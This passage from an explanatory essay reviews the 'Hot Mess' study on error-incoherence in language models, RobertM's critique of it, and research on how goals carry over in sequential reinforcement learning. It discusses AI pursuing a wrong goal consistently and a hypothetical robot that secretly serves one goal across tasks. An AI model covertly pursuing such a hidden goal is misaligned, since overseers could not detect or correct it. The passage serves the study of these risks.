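Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained transformers to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

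Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. In the table's fourth row, averaging eight answers would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.33. But an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo one attempt before making the next. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They exclude goals that developers specify badly, which a capable model might pursue very consistently.

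*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by RobertM, disputes both the conclusion and the model-size results of that paper, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. With Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group. The small transformers in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path, not because they had a different goal.

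RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure how much error there is. A model that almost never fails could score close to 1 and still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The last row of the table is an example. When a model has only one tempting wrong option, its error-incoherence on this version of the measure equals its accuracy, so a model that improves will look less coherent even if it always makes the same mistake. This effect can't easily explain the result for reasoning length, since models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longest, but it does make comparisons between small and large models hard to interpret.

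The researchers' side accepted some of this in a reply. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, and they proposed the narrower phrase "cross-sample error-consistency". *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower measure mixes failures with different causes and remedies.

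The study's most important limit for the question of unity is that it measures error-incoherence by repeating the same task. Error-incoherence shows how reliably a system carries out a task, so it is weak evidence of whether the same goal lies behind different tasks. A robot that cooked perfectly for every family would be consistent on each task but might have no purpose common to them all. A clumsy robot that secretly served one goal everywhere would still make scattered mistakes.

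Readers of RobertM's critique distinguished two kinds of coherence that people often confuse. One is the ability to bring many things together in a long effort. The other is how well a system's parts fit together compared with how well they could. A student who crams a textbook can solve more problems, but her new knowledge is poorly connected to what she already knew. Google is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees, but its parts probably work together less well. Another reader replied that solving a new problem means breaking it down into solved ones and keeping track of them over a long chain of reasoning, and that AI companies are deliberately training systems to do this. That is a reason to expect systems that can sustain a long effort, but it doesn't show that all of a system's efforts serve one end.

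Testing whether a system's parts share a common end requires comparing its behaviour across different environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports such tests on agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, covering over 100 training sequences and more than 250 environments unlike those in training. The most noticeable features of an environment strongly affected which goals carried over to new environments. Goals learned early could persist through later training and influence the goals learned afterwards. Training on separate tasks therefore doesn't guarantee separate goals, even if the agent never reflects on its own inconsistencies. But an early goal can influence later ones without governing them all.
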